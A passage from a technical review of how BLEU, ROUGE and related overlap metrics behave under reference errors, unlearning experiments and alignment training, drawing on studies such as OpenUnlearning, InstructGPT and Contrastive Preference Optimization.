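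Even so, good references do not guarantee a useful score. *References Matter* also collected new ratings of summaries written by four language models, covering 48 documents in 12 genres. Overlap and neural metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, although the references were written under detailed guidelines. One likely reason is that all the models' summaries were good. More references per document tended to help.

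As expected, very bad references make ROUGE less reliable. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) gradually replaced reference summaries with three random sentences from the source document, and found that ROUGE-1's ability to rank systems by relevance was sensitive to the change. It suggests combining ROUGE with a reference-free score when the quality of the references is unknown.

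### More accurate and more varied translations

In translation, BLEU sometimes works better with references that are not the most accurate ones. Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, a style called translationese. A system that translates literally will share more phrases with such a reference than one that writes more natural sentences.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this with 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 WMT competition. They commissioned a second professional translation of the test set and asked linguists to paraphrase both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters scored each set of references for accuracy out of 100, and the team measured how well BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking.

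| References | Accuracy rating | Kendall's correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |

The paraphrases received lower accuracy ratings but made BLEU more useful. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters found the paraphrases harder to check because their structure differed from the source. Combining two references gave no improvement over the better one alone. Two translations in the same literal style still favor literal output, so adding references helps only if their styles differ. The improvements in correlation are small for a comparison of 22 systems, but in both cases the paraphrases did better than the translations they came from.

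*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) followed with an experiment closer to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers tuned two versions of one translation system, one to raise BLEU against standard references and the other to raise it against paraphrased ones. On a new test set with standard references, the version tuned on paraphrases scored 39.8 BLEU, 5.2 points below the other, so a researcher relying on that score would have rejected it. But human raters scored it higher for both quality (4.72 versus 4.27) and fluency (63.8% versus 27.2%).

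### Errors in the references

References can be wrong as well as narrow. WMT has experts mark errors in its human reference translations just as they do for machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a study of how errors in references affect metrics, used these annotations to rank the references among the systems. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference came first in any of the three pairs. The references ranked 6th and 9th of 19 for English to German, 8th of 15 for English to Spanish, and 2nd of 15 for Japanese to Chinese. Across the three years, experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. Concern about flawed references also motivated Contrastive Preference Optimization, an alignment method for translation models.

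To test whether metrics detect such errors, Kim and colleagues took human-corrected translations of 705 English segments into German, Chinese and Korean and damaged each one in seven ways. They then scored the same machine translation against the clean and damaged references. Human judges preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of the pairs they checked. The table shows how often each metric gave the machine translation a higher score with the damaged reference. XCOMET and MetricX are learned metrics.

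| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Fragments left in English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighboring segment instead | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighboring segment added | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed by a negation | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

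The 98% for chrF, the only overlap metric tested, is hard to trust. If a machine translation has the right name, replacing that name in the reference should remove matches and lower the score. Yet chrF rose by 43 points on average, which would require the damaged references to share far more text with the machine translations than the clean ones did. The paper's example of a name swap rewords the whole German sentence, and the rise was largest when only a few names had changed. These details suggest that the damaged references differed from the clean ones in more than their names, and may have come from text closer to the machine translations. The figures for the learned metrics in that row are doubtful for the same reason.

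In the other rows, reversing the reference's meaning lowered chrF by only 5.3 points on average, while adding typing errors to 30% of the reference lowered it by 13.0. The learned metrics showed the same pattern. MetricX fell by 1.2 points on its 25-point scale for a reversed meaning and by 6.2 for the typing errors. Replacing word matching with a neural network therefore did not make the metrics most sensitive to the most serious errors.

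The reference's language also had little effect on the learned metrics' scores. MetricX fell by only 0.8 points when the reference was a translation into a third language, compared with 7.1 when it was an unrelated sentence in the right language. This is partly defensible, since a Korean translation of an English sentence still has the right meaning for judging German output. But it can cause trouble when researchers use such a metric to choose references.

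Kim and colleagues also examined errors that were already in the references. The 2024 English-to-German data have two human translations, so they scored one against the other, using only the 288 segments in which the translation being scored had no marked error. These translations averaged 59.9 chrF when the reference also had no marked error and 52.2 when it had one or more. Some of this 7.7-point gap is probably due to harder source texts, because a metric that doesn't use references also gave lower scores to the translations paired with flawed references.

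### References chosen from machine translations

In the 2026 WMT competition, ten language pairs had no human references. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built substitute references for these pairs and six others (*In the Blind*, 2026). Seven models translated 3,277 documents under different prompts, giving up to 26 candidates per document. Learned metrics that need no reference then scored the candidates, and a program chose one for each document.

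At first, a language-detection program flagged the chosen translation as being in the wrong language for 154 documents. Nine of these were false alarms, in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. For Kazakh, the chosen translation was in the wrong language for 54 of 198 documents, nearly always because a fluent Russian text was chosen. Adding a penalty for the wrong language solved the problem.

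The resulting references worked about as well as human ones for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using their own references and 0.82 using the human ones. Over all 16 language pairs, with 38 systems, the correlation was 0.63.

But GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it had written 23% of the chosen references. It had the highest chrF, while human raters placed it eighth. A good overall correlation can therefore hide a large error in the score of the one system whose output resembles the references.

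The references also varied in quality. Human raters scored those from the strongest general models within 2 points, out of 100, of the best competing systems. References from specialized open translation models scored 14 to 17 points lower. These weaker translations had often been selected for their automatic metric scores, so a high score was not enough to identify a good reference.

### Choosing references for a before-and-after comparison

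Better references can clearly reduce false alarms, especially when the old ones contain errors or reward an odd style. It is less clear how well the 74.2% agreement in *BLEUBERI* carries over to alignment papers, because the Chatbot Arena replies came from different models and users had expressed a clear preference in every pair. Two versions of one model will often give replies that users would call a tie.

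Even if BLEU kept the same accuracy, it would shrink a small difference. Suppose users would prefer the model's old reply on 55% of prompts and its new one on 45%. BLEU would prefer the old reply on

$$0.55 \times 0.742 + 0.45 \times 0.258 = 0.524$$

or 52.4% of prompts. A lead of 10 points becomes one of less than 5. For the 95% confidence interval around such a result to exclude a tie, researchers would need about 1,600 prompts, compared with about 400 if they asked users directly.

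This calculation also assumes that BLEU's errors favor each version equally often. If the new version had started using a stylistic feature that the references share, such as headings, that alone might make BLEU score it higher than the old version on a few percent more prompts. That would be enough to hide the loss, and adding prompts would not reveal it.

The source of the references therefore matters as much as their quality. Developers often train models on answers written by a stronger model. If that stronger model also writes the references, imitating it will raise the score, as it did when the DEFT researchers used references that ChatGPT had refined. If the references come from an earlier version of the model being tested, any change will look like a loss. Errors in the references cause a similar problem, because a model that learns to avoid them will overlap less with the references.

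Researchers can reduce these risks by using references that are close in length to the outputs and come from several writers or model families that had no part in the training. They should report the change in score for each set of references separately. If BLEU rises against one set and falls against another, the average change is weak evidence about quality. *References Matter* also recommends that evaluations of summaries report how much the results vary with the references.

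## Tests on models whose losses are known in advance

REBEAL tested metrics by damaging the references, not the outputs. Researchers can also damage the model by leaving a set of facts out of its training data. They train some models with the facts and others without them, ask all the models about those facts, and check whether the metric gives higher scores to the models trained on them. Nobody has to rate the answers, because researchers know from the training data which models should know more. The design is also closer to a before-and-after comparison than most correlation studies are, since the models share an architecture and differ only in their training.

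The best examples come from unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge (the "forget set") and keep the rest. Researchers need to find out what the model still knows, even though training may also have changed how it answers. ROUGE is one of their standard scores for both the lost and the kept knowledge. A high ROUGE score from a model that lacks the facts makes unlearning look like a failure, whereas in an alignment paper it would falsely suggest that the model had kept its knowledge. If a model still knows the facts but scores low, unlearning looks successful, and an alignment paper would wrongly report a loss of knowledge.

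### Faithfulness and robustness

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them in pretraining. The team trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Half learned the facts about every author, and half never saw the true facts about 20 of the authors, who are the subject of 400 questions.

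A metric could separate these groups just by detecting a familiar format, so the team varied the format too. Some models in the first group learned the facts from reworded answers or long biographies. Some in the second group trained on false answers to the same questions, or on biographies of celebrities.

A metric's faithfulness is how well it separates the two groups, measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen model that learned the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, so it misordered about 190 of the 900 possible pairs. Only one of the other 11 metrics did worse. Truth Ratio did best, at 0.95. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a correct answer and to a similar wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how the model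 words its own answer.

Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's answers are wordy, so a model can score well on ROUGE by reproducing their usual phrasing without the facts. ROUGE did better, at 0.89, on a paraphrased version of the data.

A separate test measures robustness, using models that have gone through unlearning and whose scores on the metric indicate that they have lost the facts. The researchers change each model again and check whether its score still indicates this. One change is quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. This adds no new knowledge, so if the score jumps afterward, the facts were probably still there. ROUGE did well on this test, scoring 0.93 out of 1.

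The other change is relearning, in which the researchers briefly train the model on the forgotten facts. They do the same to a model that never had the facts, and compare how much the metric rises for each:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the model that never had the facts}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

If unlearning had removed the facts, the two gains should have been similar. ROUGE scored 0.48, so the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much. They still had knowledge that was easy to bring back, despite their low ROUGE scores. Similarly, a model whose ROUGE score falls after alignment training may not have lost knowledge, although users are still worse off if it no longer gives them the answer.

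The final score combines faithfulness and robustness using the harmonic mean. ROUGE got 0.70 and came eighth of the 12.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 metrics on TOFU, again with 30 models in each group. ROUGE did worse in this test, ranking 17th with a faithfulness of 0.722. The paper's own metric ranked first, at 0.971. It copies a model's internal activations into a second model that knows the facts and measures how much worse the second model then predicts those facts.

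Lee and colleagues also changed the robustness formulas to penalize falls in a score as well as rises. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE regardless of the model's knowledge, and the old formula did not count this as an error. The lower score is an error if the aim is to measure knowledge, but correct if the aim is to measure overall quality.

ROUGE scored only 0.203 on relearning. The new formula does not explain the low score, because it gives a higher score than the old one whenever the unlearned model gains more than the model that never had the facts. A score of 0.2 means the unlearned model gained about nine times as much.

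### Better results for models that read images

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found much more favorable results in *Open-MMUnlearning*. They tested 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text, using questions about people's personal details. BLEU had the best combined score at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921.

On faithfulness alone, BLEU ranked fourth and ROUGE-L fifth. The table compares faithfulness in the three studies. The KS test checks whether a model's Truth Ratio values are distributed like those of a model that never learned the facts.

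| Metric | TOFU, 12-metric study | TOFU, 20-metric study | Image questions, 13-metric study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE (ROUGE-L for images) | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| ROUGE on paraphrased data | 0.89 | 0.832 | – |
| BLEU | – | – | 0.910 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| KS test | – | – | 0.991 |

Some of the disagreement about ROUGE may be due to chance. The image study trained only 15 models per group, one for each combination of three datasets and five learning rates. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.74 to 1 for its 0.870, and about 0.67 to 0.91 for the 0.79 in the first TOFU study. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because models in the same group also share training data.

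Neither TOFU study used BLEU, so its success does not contradict their results. BLEU may also suit this task better than ROUGE. A wrong name in the middle of a sentence removes one matching word, but it can break four matching four-word sequences. BLEU therefore falls further than ROUGE-1 when a model puts the wrong fact in a familiar sentence.

Another possible explanation is that BLEU did better by detecting wording that the models had picked up in training. The groups differ in what the models trained on, but not necessarily in what they learned. When Chen and colleagues compared unlearning methods, the model trained on the forget set filled in 13.5% of the blanks about it correctly, and a model that had never seen it filled in 12.5%. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy had a faithfulness of only 0.626, presumably because there was so little knowledge to detect. Chen and colleagues also caution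 that overlap scores may detect facts only when answers and references use similar words.

If the models had learned few of the facts, little hidden knowledge would remain to be recovered, which could also explain BLEU's score of 0.988 on relearning. BLEU's 0.998 on quantization may partly reflect how the team calculated it. They reversed each metric so that a high value meant successful forgetting. If they did this by subtracting the score from 1, and BLEU doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 after quantization, the reversed score would fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, for a robustness of 0.95. Dividing the original scores would give 0.50. Any metric with low values would look stable under this calculation.

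In one case from the same paper, ROUGE-L rose without a matching rise in knowledge. An unlearning method called MANU removes the neurons that seem most important for the forget set. After MANU, ROUGE-L on the forget set rose from 0.242 to 0.402, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 13.5% to 12.5% on filling in blanks and from 38.8% to 41.2% on multiple-choice classification. ROUGE-L probably rose because the model's answers had become more like the references in length or phrasing.

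ROUGE-L did fall when the damage was severe. Gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to make correct answers less likely, left the model scoring zero on six of seven general tests. On one set of questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, ROUGE-L fell from 0.231 to 0.003.

### Correct answers in new words

Faithfulness measures whether a metric distinguishes between models, but not whether it identifies correct answers. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. The reference answers are names, dates and other short phrases. The team compared ROUGE-L and a model judge (a language model asked whether each answer was correct) with human verdicts on 360 answers.

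Singh and colleagues plotted an ROC curve for ROUGE-L. For each cutoff score, the curve shows the share of correct answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. A perfect metric's curve reaches the top left corner, where all correct answers and no wrong ones are above the cutoff. The researchers describe ROUGE-L as "poorly aligned with human perception" and their judge as "almost optimally aligned".

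The six human raters were unanimous on 96.7% of the answers, but they saw the judge's verdict and had to say whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. This makes the judge's near-perfect result less impressive, but it probably doesn't explain ROUGE-L's poor result, since most of the questions have a definite answer that is easy to check.

Short references don't protect ROUGE from changes in style. One question in the dataset asks who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials, and the reference is "Bridget Bishop". Consider two possible answers:

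| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first person executed in the Salem witch trials was Bridget Bishop | Yes | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Sarah Bishop | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

F1 gives the wrong answer a higher score because ten of the twelve words in the correct, full-sentence answer are not in the reference. Recall scores the correct answer higher. With TOFU's longer references, however, recall can score a wrong answer highly, because a model can match most of the reference with its usual phrasing and still get the fact wrong.

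*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) gives examples of both errors from TOFU. In some, the model keeps the form of the reference answer but changes the crucial fact, and the high ROUGE-L score suggests that it retained the fact. In others, the model correctly answers a question about an author it was supposed to remember, but in new words, and the low score suggests that the knowledge is gone.

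Their results also show how often this matters. For each answer, they had GPT-4o pick the closest in meaning from the true answer, several false ones, and the answer of a model that never saw the facts. GPT-4o's choice matched the human one in 96% of 200 manually checked cases. The table gives results on the forget set for OLMo-2-7B, an open model. UNDIAL, NPO and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Answers closest to the true one |
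| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the facts | 0.71 | 81% |
| Never trained on the facts | 0.37 | 1% |
| After UNDIAL | 0.39 | 52% |
| After NPO | 0.33 | 29% |
| After RMU | 0.14 | 8% |

(The 1% is artificially low, because that model's own answers were among the options.)

Just over half of UNDIAL's answers were still closest to the truth, although its ROUGE-L score was only 0.02 above that of a model that never had the facts, which would suggest that nearly all the knowledge was gone. If UNDIAL had been an alignment method and these facts had been worth keeping, ROUGE-L would have greatly exaggerated the loss. RMU scored far below the model that never had the facts because RMU often refuses to answer, while that model guesses in the expected style.

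The models trained with and without the facts also show how much knowledge a one-point drop in ROUGE represents, at least on this test. OLMo-2-7B scored 34 points lower when trained without any of the facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 with them and 0.39 without, a difference of 60 points. If the score falls in proportion to the facts lost, a one-point drop means that OLMo has lost about 3% of them and Llama about 1.7%. Alignment papers rarely have such a conversion rate. This one holds only while the style of the answers stays the same, and UNDIAL shows how badly it can fail when the style changes.

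### Applying the design to alignment training

The losses in these experiments are much larger than the ones that alignment papers usually try to rule out. The AUC of 0.79 is for models that had seen either all the facts in question or none of them. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

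where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a $d$ of 1.14. If losing a tenth of the facts moved the average a tenth as far, the AUC would be 0.53, barely better than guessing. Comparing two versions of one model would remove some of this noise, because much of it comes from the deliberate differences in training format. Alignment training, however, changes the format as well.

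The experiments also cover only one kind of loss, the removal of facts about invented authors. A model can keep every fact and still become worse at reasoning, following instructions or organizing a long answer. Overlap metrics also suit short factual questions better than open-ended requests, where ROUGE would probably be worse at distinguishing good models from damaged ones.

None of these five papers applies the design to alignment training. To do so, researchers could train four groups of models. The first would keep both its knowledge and its style, the second would lose some knowledge, the third would adopt the style of an aligned chatbot, and the fourth would do both. A useful metric would drop for the second and fourth groups and stay steady for the third. The results for UNDIAL and MANU suggest that ROUGE-L would not stay steady for the third.

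The researchers could also vary the size of the loss. Lee and colleagues did this for their own metric, which runs from 0 (all the knowledge is intact) to 1 (all of it is gone). In their test, 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant facts scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. Running the same test with ROUGE, then repeating it after a change of style, would show how small a loss ROUGE can detect in the conditions that alignment training creates.

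## Scores and human judgments before and after alignment training

The most direct test is to compute a model's overlap scores before and after alignment training and have people judge outputs from both versions. Four studies from 2020 to 2024 come close to this, though only two have overlap scores and human ratings for the same task. Their models are weak by today's standards, but the studies are still relevant because the training changed both the style and the quality of the models' writing, and alignment papers use overlap scores in the same situation.

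### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by the posts' own authors, then RLHF, for which paid labelers chose the better of two summaries for many posts. They also used the post authors' summaries as the references for ROUGE.

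Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback raised the share of summaries with a perfect overall rating from 20% to 45%. The model trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of its lead over the supervised model. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred its summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

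When each model always chose its most probable next token, as it did in the human evaluation, ROUGE moved in the opposite direction, and the feedback models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones. With more random sampling, the feedback models scored higher.

One of the paper's examples shows how a better summary can score lower. A young man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. By the usual ROUGE-1 count, which treats "I'm" as two words, the supervised model's summary and the feedback model's summary each share 11 words with the 21-word reference. The supervised model used 25 words, for an F1 of 22/46, or 0.48. The feedback model used 29, for an F1 of 22/50, or 0.44. It used some of its extra words to say that he is nervous. The reference describes him as terrified, but ROUGE doesn't count words with similar meanings as matches.

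In this study, quality improved greatly while ROUGE barely changed, so researchers relying on ROUGE would have overlooked the gain. ROUGE can also miss a loss of this size. If a developer had started with the feedback model and ended up with the supervised one, the share of top-rated summaries would have fallen from 45% to 20% while ROUGE rose slightly. Alignment training doesn't normally undo human feedback, so this reversed comparison is weak evidence of how often ROUGE gives false assurance.

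On news articles, ROUGE scores were consistent with the labelers' ratings. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, which had trained only on Reddit posts, had an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, against 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model. The feedback models also had higher ROUGE scores, which may be partly because their summaries were longer. The feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the supervised model's 127, while the references averaged 314, so a longer summary had more chances to match. Another model of the same size, fine-tuned on the news references themselves, had a much higher ROUGE score than the feedback model but a rating only 0.15 points higher.

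### How training can change a metric's reliability

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that a labeler preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a metric could not do well just by giving higher scores to the better model's summaries. The table shows agreement with a single labeler, with standard errors, for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

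| Compared with a labeler's choice | Supervised model | After human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
| Reward model | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| Another labeler | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

ROUGE predicted human judgments only weakly before alignment training and no better than chance afterward. Choosing the longer summary predicted them about as well after training as before.

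Labelers also agreed less with one another after the training, so the pairs had become harder to judge. A simple model suggests how much of ROUGE's decline this explains. Suppose that one summary in each pair is better, that a labeler picks it with probability $p$ and a metric with probability $q$, and that their errors are independent. If $L$ is the agreement between two labelers and $A$ is the agreement between the metric and a labeler, then

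$$2L - 1 = (2p - 1)^2, \qquad 2A - 1 = (2q - 1)(2p - 1)$$

When $L$ falls from 0.708 to 0.604, $(2p-1)^2$ halves, so $2p-1$ falls to about 71% of its earlier value. A metric that is as accurate as before should then keep 71% of its margin above chance. For the reward model, this predicts that agreement falls from 69.7% to 63.9%, close to the observed 62.3%. For ROUGE, it predicts a fall from 56.9% to 54.9%, but agreement fell to 49.9%. ROUGE itself therefore seems to have become less accurate, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the labelers' agreement rate after training is uncertain by several points.

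A plausible reason is that human feedback removed the failures that ROUGE detects best. For one post about a confusing relationship, the supervised model's summary did little more than repeat the title, and a labeler gave it 2 out of 7. The feedback model's summary got 7. Their ROUGE-1 scores also differed clearly, at 0.20 and 0.36. Once most summaries cover the main points, the remaining differences are more often in accuracy or emphasis, which word overlap measures poorly.

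Researchers usually justify a metric by citing a meta-evaluation, which can only cover models that existed at the time. If alignment training changes which errors a model makes, the metric may work on the old version's outputs and fail on the new version's. Checking the metric again on outputs from after the training would reveal this. Having people compare the old and new outputs for the same prompt would be better still, since the alignment paper is making that comparison.

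### Choosing outputs by ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a higher ROUGE score means a better summary. For each post, they picked the highest-scoring summary from up to 2,048 candidates, all from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with the references. The researchers repeated the test with several reward models in place of ROUGE.

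When ROUGE was used to pick summaries from a pool of candidates, quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a substantially lower level, than when any of the reward models was used. Beyond that peak, larger pools gave higher ROUGE scores but worse summaries. Chang and colleagues had much more success with BLEU as a training reward, but their references came partly from strong language models. The Reddit references were written by ordinary users, and labelers often preferred the feedback model's summaries, so making summaries more like those references is a poor way to improve them.

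In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the reward model, stronger optimization first improved the summaries, then made them worse. Eventually, higher predicted reward corresponded to lower human preference. A rising reward therefore can't show whether a falling ROUGE score reflects worse output, although alignment papers often report only these two numbers.

### InstructGPT's falling scores

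Two years later, OpenAI applied the same approach to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by labelers and then used RLHF. They also tried a variant, which they named InstructGPT, that mixed in updates on GPT-3's original pretraining data. These are the scores of the largest models (175 billion parameters) when the prompt contained no worked examples, with ROUGE-L on a 100-point scale.

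| Test | Measure | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French-to-English translation | BLEU | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | Token F1 | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage) | Token F1 | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | Accuracy (%) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
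| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | Accuracy (%) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Summarization | ROUGE-L | 19.6 | 22.7 | 22.0 |

RLHF cut BLEU on translation by 38%, F1 on SQuADv2 by 32% and F1 on DROP by more than half. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by only 5%, and accuracy on RTE rose by a quarter. ROUGE-L on summarization also rose, even though it measures overlap, as BLEU does. A paper comparing the same two models could therefore have reported no alignment tax if it tested only summarization, or a severe one if it tested only translation.

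Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Adding the pretraining data recovered about two thirds of the lost BLEU without changing labelers' preferences much, so most of the loss was not necessary to produce outputs that people liked.

The labelers rated answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, not the translations that BLEU scored, so their ratings don't prove that BLEU was wrong. Nearly half of these prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story, and the paper's breakdown of the prompts has no category for translation. A model can become more useful to these customers while getting worse at translating French.

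The paper lists separate ROUGE-L scores for summaries of 2,354 news articles and 2,500 Reddit posts, but the two rows are identical to three decimals for all twelve models. This is almost certainly a copying error, so one dataset has no reliable result, and it's impossible to tell which. The translation scores have no error bars because the software didn't provide them. A drop of nearly 15 BLEU points on 1,500 sentences is too large to be explained by the choice of sentences, but smaller differences between the models are harder to interpret.

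### Real losses or a new style of answering

Ouyang and colleagues describe the drops as losses of performance, but the new models may have given correct answers in different words. In the paper's sample question for DROP, the model has to find the second-largest age group in a city, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct, but its token F1 is only 0.46.

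The paper's second set of results helps separate the two explanations. Here the prompt included worked examples, either 15 translated sentences or four more passages with questions and answers. The examples show the model what form the answer should take, so a loss that comes from style should shrink. The table gives the trained model's change from GPT-3 in points. GPT-3 also received the examples wherever the trained model did. QuAC is another set of questions about a passage, asked as a conversation.

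| Test | RLHF, no examples | RLHF, with examples | With pretraining data, no examples | With pretraining data, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation (BLEU) | −14.8 | −13.4 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −20.6 | −17.8 | −4.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP (F1) | −14.5 | −7.5 | −12.3 | −1.9 |
| QuAC (F1) | −8.0 | −9.4 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | −3.8 | −3.2 | +2.6 | +2.9 |

For InstructGPT, the version trained with pretraining data, style explains most of the loss in question answering. With four examples in the prompt, its deficit shrank from 12 points to 2 on DROP and disappeared on SQuADv2. The model therefore still had the facts and reading skills that the examples brought back. Users who don't supply examples might dislike the longer answers or prefer them, and F1 doesn't measure their preference.

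The version without pretraining data is harder to explain. Examples in the prompt removed about half of its loss on DROP but little of its loss on translation or SQuADv2, and none on QuAC. This favors a real loss of ability, though RLHF may have made the model's habits so strong that it no longer copied the form of the examples. So although recovery with examples is good evidence of a style change, a lack of recovery doesn't rule one out.

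The smallest GPT-3 model in the study, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 30.65 BLEU on French translation and 51.97 F1 on SQuADv2, both without examples. The 175-billion-parameter model after RLHF scored 24.16 and 43.68. It's hard to believe that RLHF made a model more than a hundred times larger worse than the small one at French and reading comprehension. Some of the drop probably came from outputs in an unexpected form, but we would have to read them to know how much.

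The losses also arose at different stages. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelers' demonstrations lowered DROP from 27.53 to 15.79, and examples restored all of that loss, which suggests that it came from a new answer format. The same stage lowered BLEU by only 2 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it by another 13. Drops of similar size in the final table can therefore have different causes, which a single score per model would not show.

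The recovery of BLEU with pretraining data is also ambiguous, because training on ordinary web text could restore a model's knowledge of French, its earlier habit of continuing a document without comment, or both.

### Do BLEU, F1 and accuracy move together?

InstructGPT's results compare only a few finished models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the scores throughout training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions and used the result as their "before" model. They then trained it on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model picked the best reply to each prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on those replies.

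As the reward rose, the overlap scores (BLEU on French-to-English translation and F1 on SQuAD and DROP) kept falling. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests of common sense and reading rose at first and fell later, so the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions early in training.

A change in style would produce this early pattern, because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on how a model words a free answer, but a real loss that began with translation would produce it too. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it used a different kind of score for each kind of task. Scoring the same answers for both overlap with the reference and correctness would have separated the effect of the metric from that of the task.

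Lin and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the losses. Simply averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between reward and test scores than nearly all the other methods they tried. Mixing in pretraining data, as OpenAI had done, did better than averaging only on reading comprehension. The team then developed a refinement that averages different layers in different proportions, and tested it on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters:

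| Model | Win rate judged by GPT-4 (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy, %) | Translation (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose in both models, so the measures moved in the same direction here. F1 and BLEU rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points and accuracy by at most 0.2. The table has no error bars, and the smallest gains could be chance. Averaging also pulls a model back toward its earlier style, which could raise overlap without restoring any ability. GPT-4 and reward models made all the quality judgments, so the study doesn't show whether people noticed a difference.

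Researchers who measure the alignment tax today often rely on accuracy tests, such as the six benchmarks that Sun and colleagues average. These tests avoid some of the problems with wording, but they don't show how alignment training has affected longer texts such as translations and summaries.

### Better translations with lower BLEU

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings and BLEU for the same translation task. The researchers started with ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter language model that some of them had already fine-tuned for translation. For each source sentence, they collected three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. They scored all three with two learned metrics that don't use a reference, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. They then labeled the translation with the highest average score as preferred and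 the one with the lowest as rejected.

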